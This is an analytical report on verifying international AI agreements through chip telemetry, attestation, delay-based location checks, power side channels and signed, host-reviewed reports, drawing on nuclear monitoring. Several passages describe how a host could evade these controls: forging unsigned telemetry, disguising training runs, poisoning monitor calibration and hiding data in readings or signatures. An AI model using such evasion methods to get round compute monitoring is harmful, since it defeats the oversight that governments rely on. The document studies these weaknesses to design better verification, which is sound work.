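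Transmitting the pictures themselves every hour would have made a larger difference. Iran could still have cut the connection, but the IAEA would have kept the pictures it had already received. A long review period gives the host control over past as well as future data, so an inspector who accepts one should consider how much data it could tolerate losing at once. If the host may hold seven days of data, a refusal to release it deprives the inspector of a week of past evidence. In Iran, the IAEA lost about sixteen months of evidence, from February 2021 to June 2022.

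The dispute moved beyond data after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) described the resulting suspension of its inspections as complete. According to a later IAEA report, its Director General told Iran that the safeguards agreement itself could not be suspended under any circumstances, and asked for a special report on Iran's enriched uranium. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but the IAEA still needed access to the damaged ones and to the uranium.

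A year later, Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the IAEA's further concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspectors. Not knowing how many centrifuges Iran has built makes it harder to judge what such a plant might contain. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

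## What AI chips report today and who can read it

An inspector could start monitoring AI chips with instruments that are already in place. The chips constantly measure their power use, temperature and activity, because data-centre operators need these readings, called *telemetry*, to find failing parts and stay within their power budgets. Newer chips can also sign a report about their identity and firmware, but the signature does not cover the telemetry.

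### What the chips measure

Much of today's AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA is the leading supplier. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what its monitoring software collects from each machine:

| Kind of reading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Power | Watts in use, and total energy in millijoules since the driver was last reloaded |
| Temperature | Heat of the GPU, its memory and the main processor, and time lost to overheating |
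| Activity | Share of the time that the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI, were busy |
| Memory | Amount in use, and how busy the memory was |
| Traffic | Bytes sent over NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, and PCIe, which connects them to the rest of the computer |
| Errors | Memory faults and failed connections |
| Identity | Serial number, firmware and driver versions, network addresses |

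These readings reveal a lot about what a chip is doing. Weeks of heavy tensor-core use and NVLink traffic across thousands of GPUs would suggest someone is training a large model. NVIDIA recommends one of the tensor-core readings for tuning compressed models, and notes that the energy counter can show which customers use the most power. An operator may consider such information a commercial secret and want to check what data leaves the facility.

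### From a key in the chip to a signed report

*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about its own identity and the firmware it runs. Each GPU that supports it contains a private key, and a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA vouches for the matching public key. Intel (2026), which runs a service for checking these statements, describes the process:

1. The software requesting the check supplies a fresh random number.
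2. The NVIDIA driver on the server passes the number to the GPU and collects a signed report. The report contains the number and *measurements*, which are fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings.
3. The checking service follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and verifies the signature and the random number.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the firmware and driver.
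5. It issues a signed result with an overall pass or fail.

Although the driver runs on the owner's server, the random number and the signature prevent the owner from replaying an old report or changing a new one.

Intel's sample result gives each GPU's identifying number, its firmware and driver versions, and confirmation that its debugging functions are off. It includes no data on power, temperature or utilisation, so an inspector can't tell from it whether a GPU that passes spent the last month training a forbidden model or sitting idle.

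The owner can run the checking software locally, but the reference values and certificate status still come from NVIDIA. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone is incomplete, and recommends attesting a protected environment on the main processor at the same time. Otherwise the result gives little information about the other software on the server, including any program that collects telemetry.

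### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* combines telemetry and attestation in one service. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves. It became generally available, for free, in May 2026. A small program on each server, the *agent*, sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and the owner sees them on a dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

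The owner can check in some detail what the agent collects, because NVIDIA (2026) publishes the source code and the agent can write its readings to local files. The agent only reads from the machine and does not change any settings.

This openness does not help an inspector, because the owner also controls the computer that runs the agent. The agent takes its readings from a database on that computer and then sends them. NVIDIA describes no hardware signature on the readings, and the code handles attestation separately. An administrator could change a tensor-core reading from 0.9 to 0.1 in the database, or rewrite the agent to do it automatically. The GPU would still pass attestation, because its firmware would be unchanged.

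| What the service receives | Source | What prevents the owner from changing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU identity and measurements of its firmware and settings | The GPU's signed report | The GPU's signature |
| Power, temperature, activity, memory, traffic, errors | The agent | Nothing in the hardware |
| Serial number, network addresses and version numbers in the inventory | The agent | Nothing in the hardware, although the signed report can expose a false firmware version |
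| "Compute zone", such as a data centre or country | A label the owner assigns | Nothing |

The signed part also has limited coverage. NVIDIA offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence only for its two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and runs it daily or on demand. The older Hopper chips can attest elsewhere, for example through Intel's service, but Fleet Intelligence supports them only without attestation.

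### An export inspector and a cloud company

Fleet Intelligence became more like an inspection tool on 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for *neoclouds* (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to operators that refuse.

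The agency now acts as the inspector and the cloud company as the host. Attestation gives the agency good evidence that a particular GPU still exists, runs approved firmware and can respond to a new challenge. Power and activity readings are useful if the operator is honest, but a dishonest one can forge them.

The dashboard can show a gap when an enrolled server stops reporting, but it shows nothing for a server that the operator never enrolled. To find unenrolled servers, the agency would need to compare the enrolled GPUs with NVIDIA's sales records. The energy counter might reveal work done during a gap, but it resets to zero when somebody reloads the driver.

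As with a seismometer, the last digits of the readings could hide a message. A GPU drawing 700 watts uses 700,000 millijoules every second, so its owner cannot predict the last few digits of the energy counter. If a rigged chip hid a message in the last four digits and the agent sent one reading a minute, each GPU could leak about 2.3 kilobytes a day. Because the readings are unsigned, the host can remove these digits by rounding the counter to the nearest thousand joules before sending it. Rounding would invalidate a signed reading. The attestation signature could hide less data, because the GPU normally signs only once a day. An ECDSA signature with 384-bit numbers could hide about 48 bytes.

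A third party could verify a signed attestation report years later, but it would have to trust NVIDIA, which designed the chip, vouches for its key and supplies the reference values. American auditors and an American company's customers may accept this, but a rival government could object that NVIDIA might have kept a copy of the key.

### Estimating location from delay

The "compute zone" is a poor guide to a GPU's location because the owner chooses the label. The notes for version 1.3.0 in NVIDIA's *Releases* list an option for setting it on the agent. The agent also reports a public internet address, but IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, warns that such addresses are easy to fake by routing traffic through another country.

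A more promising method is to measure how long a GPU takes to answer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that used this delay to indicate which country a chip is in (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, carried by The Standard). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as working this way. NVIDIA's list of the data the agent collects doesn't include delay measurements, but the company's servers could time the exchange themselves.

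Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a GPU and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later, the GPU can be at most about 200 kilometres away by fibre, or 300 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A reply from a GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the GPU is nearby.

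A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a smuggler can add delay. Suppose the only server is in San Francisco. Shanghai is about 3,700 kilometres closer to it than Singapore is, so a smuggler in Shanghai could imitate a GPU in Singapore by waiting an extra 37 milliseconds before answering. The inspector therefore needs a trusted server near each place where the chips are supposed to be.

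The GPU itself also has to sign the answer that the inspector times. If the server timed only an ordinary network message, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a GPU in China. If the answer has to be a signed response to a fresh random number, the smuggler would have to extract the GPU's key or compromise the GPU to fake it. The inspector has to allow for the time that signing takes. If the allowance is 10 milliseconds too generous, the radius of the circle in which the GPU might be grows by 1,000 kilometres.

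Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of the location estimate at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from another news site. A signal travels that distance and back by fibre in about a third of a millisecond, so ordinary delays in network equipment can easily make the estimate worse. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes NVIDIA's method as about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address.

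Delay can usually distinguish a GPU in China from one in Malaysia, but not a GPU in one data centre from one in the data centre next door. It may not even separate Singapore from Malaysia, since data centres on either side of the strait can be less than 20 miles apart. Delay also cannot identify who is using the GPU, so a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia over the internet would look the same as any other customer.

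### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to write rules for either tracking exported advanced chips or monitoring inventories of them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

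The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA took a different view in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act and once designed chips as a physicist. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." The interview was published on 12 November 2026 and is summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). NVIDIA's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

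Foster's account is plausible, although he has an interest in the bill's success. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on the company's H100 chips. Less than three weeks after the interview, NVIDIA announced that it would require a location tool for some customers.

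What counts as feasible depends on how the Commerce Department implements the law. The draft that MIT Technology Review described would allow inspections of facilities, statements by companies (called attestations, though no chip signs them), or signals from the chips. Inspections and company statements need no new technology. Under the strictest option, a GPU would signal its location when it comes online. NVIDIA can probably build this, but Foster's account doesn't establish how well it would work against a smuggler who controls the server and the network.

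### China's concern about tracking and backdoors

Around the end of July 2025, the Chinese government summoned NVIDIA's representatives over American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA sold in China. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported a few days later that the United States was exploring software or physical changes to chips that would help locate them. NVIDIA said in its December 2025 announcement of Fleet Intelligence that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

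This denial is compatible with delay-based location, which needs only a chip that can sign an answer, ordinary software and some well-placed servers. Owners can choose not to install the agent unless a sales condition or a law requires it. The worry about kill switches also has some basis in American proposals. Before the Chip Security Act appeared, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. These plans are not evidence that the H20 has a kill switch, and the available reports of Beijing's accusation contain no technical proof of one.

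The open-source agent does little to reassure a suspicious host, because the most important code is in the chip's firmware. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, asked how anyone could remotely shut down a GPU, which sits inside a computer and does not handle network traffic. The objection is reasonable for a GPU on its own, but NVIDIA also makes network cards and switches, and many AI servers contain both.

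These network devices can also attest to their firmware, as NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains. A successful attestation confirms only that the device runs the firmware NVIDIA intended, which gives little assurance to a host that distrusts NVIDIA. Such a host would get more protection by placing another manufacturer's equipment between the servers and the outside world to block all traffic the host has not approved.

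## Signed, reviewable chip reports for an agreement on AI

Fleet Intelligence can give an export agency signed evidence of which chips a company has, but its readings of what those chips do are unsigned. Rival governments would want both signed, and the host would want to read everything before it was sent. Several papers propose ways for chips, or devices next to them, to report to a foreign inspector. In 2026 researchers tested some of the measurements, mostly on single chips or in simulation, but no host reviewed the data first.

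### What the proposals would have chips report

Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal in the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* As later papers describe it, chips would log their activity, and the inspector would re-run parts of a declared training run to check the claimed results.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. In the first, AI chips sign *workload certificates*, statements that a particular model came from particular code and data. Two more layers use devices separate from the chips. One uses network taps to copy the data passing between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure power or heat. The other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own.

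Baker and colleagues give the host considerable control over the separate devices. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design. The host could scan the devices for additions, take a random sample apart and oversee their manufacture. It could also physically limit how much the devices send and what they send, which amounts to a form of host review. For tests on the host's models, the paper suggests a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that the inspector supplies and the host guards. If the host knows which tests the inspector will run, it can work out some of the results in advance and check the data leaving the cluster for anything extra.

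Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose *compute accounting*. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector checks enough of it to show that too few unchecked chip-hours remain for a large forbidden training run. To protect the host's secrets, the checks would take place in a data centre that both sides trust, or on hardware that runs only code both have approved. They also propose a method that needs very little reporting, in which groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be enough to send out text but not to take part in a larger training run. They expect most of these methods to need years of development, but argue that physical inspections can often substitute for them.

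A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes continuous on-site verification of chip use, which could include measuring power, heat and network traffic. It cites START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the telemetry from their missile tests. Each side also had to give the other any playback equipment and format information needed to interpret the data. The missile's owner could always read the data because its engineers had designed the transmitter.

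Some of this literature does not consider what the host may see. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies verification mechanisms, assesses only their technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

The proposal most like the designs for nuclear monitoring comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They would put a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world:

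1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, the host and the inspector choose them together.
2. A processor hashes the content of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the host an identical copy of what goes to the inspector. The host recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
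4. The host stores the original traffic. If the inspector challenges a hash, the host sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspector.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can watch their output. The host's equipment also re-times the hashes on their way to the inspector, so the host could presumably cut the connection if it found something wrong. The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

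The gateway's main unsolved problem is hidden messages going the other way, from a host smuggling out the results of forbidden work. The inspector cannot reproduce a language model's output exactly, so the host could hide about 0.1 bits in each *token*, or word fragment. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel could carry 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

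### Signing on the chip or beside it

A chip that signs its own reports can describe the code and data directly and needs no extra equipment. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

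*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way to identify a chip's workload without relying on telemetry that the operator can forge. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

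Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The software still recognised at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates to the model with long stretches of inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98 percent.

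In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check whether a GPU was doing only what its operator had declared. The software learned from recordings of declared work and needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. An inspector could instead look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of GPUs, which a large training run would probably cause.

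A host could also spoil the calibration recordings from which the monitor learns. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of these recordings exceeded it. When 18 five-second recordings of training were added to 340 of declared work, training made up 5 percent of the total, and the threshold rose to the level of the training recordings. In the hidden training run that most resembled declared work, the monitor then missed every piece and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Ninety seconds of undeclared training during calibration could therefore disable the monitor, so inspectors would have to watch the calibration closely.

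An advantage of a separate power meter is that, if rigged, it could send out only current readings, whereas a rigged chip could send out parts of the model in its memory. But the inspector has to make sure that all the power passes through the meter. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

Network taps capture more information than power meters, but they are harder to install. Baker and colleagues note that tapping every connection between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of which sits in the same package as the chip. The inspector also learns little from encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

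The host's random sample could easily miss a few altered devices. Suppose the inspector supplies 100,000 meters and the host dismantles 300. If 1 percent of the meters contain a hidden transmitter, the host will find at least one about 95 percent of the time. If only ten meters do, the host's chance is 3 percent, and it would have to dismantle about 26,000 to raise that to 95 percent. Ten transmitters could be enough for espionage. The host therefore also needs to give every device the faster scan that Baker and colleagues suggest, and it should control the cables that carry the meters' data.

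### What the readings would give away

Readings detailed enough to identify training can also reveal details of the model. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, considered a cloud customer who shares a GPU with another user and can read its power and temperature without special privileges. From two minutes of readings, taken seven times a second, their software identified the family of a language model with 95 percent accuracy and that of an image model with 91 percent. The software chose from a known set of public models, so a secret design would be harder to recognise. But it also inferred basic design features, such as the number of layers.

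When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA, the company replied that customers with sensitive work should turn telemetry off. A host could hardly follow that advice under a treaty that required telemetry.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar attack on private content that a known model has retained. *Kraken* (2026) infers a model's parameters from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, so a host should be especially wary of sensors that record more than power.

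Network records can be just as revealing, even without the content of the messages. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of which machines on a commercial training platform had communicated, when, and how much data they had sent. One minute of records was enough to identify every training job and how its owner had divided the work among the GPUs. The software could also reconstruct the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent. Such records would be very useful to an inspector, but they would also reveal when a defence ministry was training a model and how many chips it was using.

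A tap on the outside connection could expose customers too. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded the sizes and timing of encrypted packets from 28 language models as they answered questions. They trained software on this data to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of these conversations among 10,000 times as many others without a false alarm. Padding the packets, sending tokens in batches and adding dummy packets each reduced the leak, but none removed it.

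### How coarse the readings can be

The obvious compromise is to give the inspector coarser readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98 percent accuracy using only a chip's own counters, read once a second. Their most effective disguise reduced detection to 43 percent. The method does not need the host's code, model or data, but it works only if the readings have not been falsified.

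A meter on the power supply of a whole site would reveal less about individual chips, because it measures the combined consumption of thousands of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether such readings could still reveal training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls with each cycle. Their software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs when the meter took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

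When each reading was an average over a full second, detection fell to about a third. If a site repeatedly draws 100 megawatts for 0.6 seconds and then 70 megawatts for 0.4 seconds, every one-second average is 88 megawatts and the cycle disappears from the readings. An agreement that allowed only slower power readings would give the host more privacy but remove the signal this method needs.

Total energy is an even weaker guide. The energy a calculation needs depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. The host can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work the inspector could not rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran the declared kind of work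 the whole time. Using measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, they found a worst-case fraction of 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide a fraction of at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the worst-case fraction fell to 0.059.

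Even 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden work on a large site. If the A100 results applied to 100,000 chips that could each perform 10^15 operations a second, the hidden work could reach 10^26 operations in a little over six months at 0.059, or in four weeks at 0.41. The United States briefly required developers to report training runs above that level.

Combining readings from many chips therefore seems to protect the host better than slowing down the readings from each chip. If the inspector needs data on individual chips, one-minute averages of tensor-core activity and of traffic between chips would still show a large training run, but not the power cycle. Those readings have to come from the chips or from network taps, so the inspector also needs some protection against false readings.

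### An hourly report, worked through

The following design is an illustration that combines methods from nuclear monitoring with the readings discussed above. It is not taken from any of the proposals. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and a reporting unit in each chip produces a 20-byte record every minute:

| Field | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number | 4 | 48,213 |
| Sequence number | 4 | 301,447 |
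| Start of the minute | 4 | 14:07 on 3 March |
| Average power, to the nearest 50 watts | 2 | 650 |
| Tensor-core activity, to the nearest 10 percent | 1 | 90 |
| Data sent to other chips, to the nearest 100 gigabytes | 4 | 9,300 |
| Status, such as a recent restart | 1 | Normal |

The records then go through these steps:

1. The host loads a secret seed into each reporting unit at the start. The unit uses it to compute a salt for every record, and hashes the salt and the record together.
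2. The unit sends the record to a signing box on the site, with a message authentication code that only the unit and the box can compute. These codes never leave the site.
3. Every hour the box arranges the six million hashes by chip and minute, with a marked blank for any missing record, and combines them in a Merkle tree with 23 levels. It signs the root hash together with the site's number, the hour and the previous root. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature per message.
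4. The host recomputes the root from the records and its seed, checks the signature, and forwards the signed root within ten minutes.
5. The host then has seven days to review that hour's records, which take up 120 megabytes. It may withhold some of them if it gives a reason.
6. The host releases the other records with their salts, and supplies hashes in place of those it withheld.

Suppose one rack of 64 chips spent the hour on work for the defence ministry. Its 3,840 records can share a single branch of the tree, so the host can replace them with one 32-byte hash. The inspector can still see which chips and which hour are missing.

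The inspector checks the signature, the root and the sequence numbers, and counts the blanks and the withheld records. It also compares the total power the chips reported with the reading from its own meter on the site's supply. If 8,000 chips were busy for three weeks and exchanged a lot of data, but the host had declared ordinary inference, the inspector would have good reason to ask more questions.

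If the host does not want to release every record, the inspector could choose 3,200 at random after receiving the root. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a sample of this size has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record if one in a thousand is false. The sample would take up about 2.5 megabytes, including the hashes that link each record to the root. The inspector would need other evidence to recognise a false record, because it would still match its hash.

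The limit on how many chips a host may withhold can be based on how much work it could do unseen. If it permanently withheld 1 percent of the chips, those 1,000 chips would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. With 10 percent, it would need less than four months. A host with several sites could divide the work among them, so the limit should apply to all its chips together.

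### How much the reports could hide

Signing once an hour for the whole site greatly reduces the room for subliminal channels. The table assumes that a signature contains up to 32 bytes that a rigged device can choose freely:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hidden capacity per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip signs every minute | 100,000 × 1,440 × 32 bytes | 4.6 gigabytes |
| Every chip signs every hour | 100,000 × 24 × 32 bytes | 77 megabytes |
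| One signature an hour for the site | 24 × 32 bytes | 768 bytes |
| The same, with only one valid signature per message | None to choose | 0 |

Rigged chips could send out a one-terabyte model in about seven months at 4.6 gigabytes a day. At 768 bytes a day they could never send out the model, but they could still leak 24 encryption keys of 32 bytes each day. The illustration therefore uses a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report.

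The readings themselves are a larger problem. If a rigged unit could nudge the rounding of one field in each record, 100,000 chips could hide 18 megabytes of data a day. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 150 years, but a password would take only moments. The host could reduce the leak further by releasing totals for groups of chips and opening individual records only when the inspector asked for them.

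Aggregation has several drawbacks for the inspector. The inspector waits up to an hour for a commitment to the data. As with the Red Box, a fault or a stolen key in one device affects every chip on the site. The inspector also never sees the codes that link the records to individual chips, so it has to trust that the box checked them.

To restore that link, each chip could also sign its own records. The signatures would stay on the site, and their hashes would be included in the tree. The inspector could then ask for 100 signatures a day, chosen at random. These could carry at most 3,200 hidden bytes, and the chips would not know in advance which ones the inspector would choose.

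### Where the comparison with nuclear monitoring holds

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. In both fields, inspectors have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and track equipment that also has peaceful uses. States accepted a good deal of intrusion under nuclear agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

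Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, all of which came after weaker ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test verification methods. It classes location checks based on response delay as "not invasive" and short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips as "relatively invasive".

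The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Signed chip reports would miss undeclared chips in the same way.

The question of who built the sensor is harder for AI. A state that hosts a test-ban station runs the equipment itself. If it distrusts a foreign seismometer, it can examine it and put its own next to it. An AI company may have to buy its chips from the inspecting state, and it cannot examine every circuit in them. If the host makes its own chips, the inspector has the same problem. Baker and colleagues answer that separate devices can be much simpler than AI chips, and that manufacturers can design them for security from the start. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. However, a simple external device cannot detect everything that happens inside a chip.

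In chip reporting, the sensor is part of what the inspector wants to check. An underground explosion does not adapt to the seismometer, but a host can rewrite its training software to avoid detection. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried eight ways of disguising the power cycle in their simulated data centre. The most effective, randomly varying the amount of work in each step, let 13 percent of runs escape detection over a day. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Proponents can reasonably say that a method which nearly doubles the computing needed to cheat is useful even if it sometimes fails. A host could also smooth out the cycle by putting batteries between the chips and the meter, which would not slow the training. The inspector would then need a meter between the chips and the batteries.

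The quantity of data is also far larger. A test-ban station produces about 12 megabytes a day, and the site in the illustration would produce 2.9 gigabytes of records, even after rounding. Kimpson's probe produced about 35 gigabytes a day from a single GPU, which would be 3.5 million gigabytes from 100,000 GPUs. No security officer could read that much, so the host would have to trust its own software to notice anything sensitive. With hashing, the host doesn't have to send most of the data, but it still has to store them in case the inspector asks for them.

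Outside evidence is scarcer too. If a host falsifies its seismic data, its neighbours may still record the explosion, but nobody abroad has an instrument that detects a training run. Baker and colleagues propose filling part of this gap with whistleblowers and interviews, since large AI projects have involved hundreds of people (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4). They acknowledge that this protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work.

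Review also delays detection, which matters more when the inspector hopes to stop something still under way. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days to train its largest Llama 3 model, according to Jiang and colleagues. With a seven-day review, the inspector would receive the first day's records on the eighth day, with most of the run still to come. A three-day training job would be over before the inspector saw any of its records.

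The host could let an automatic monitor on the site send one unreviewed bit an hour, meaning either "as declared" or "not as declared". A rigged monitor could use these messages to leak at most 24 bits a day. Kimpson compares a "not as declared" alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan. After an alarm, a host with an innocent explanation would have a reason to finish its review early and release the records that support the explanation.
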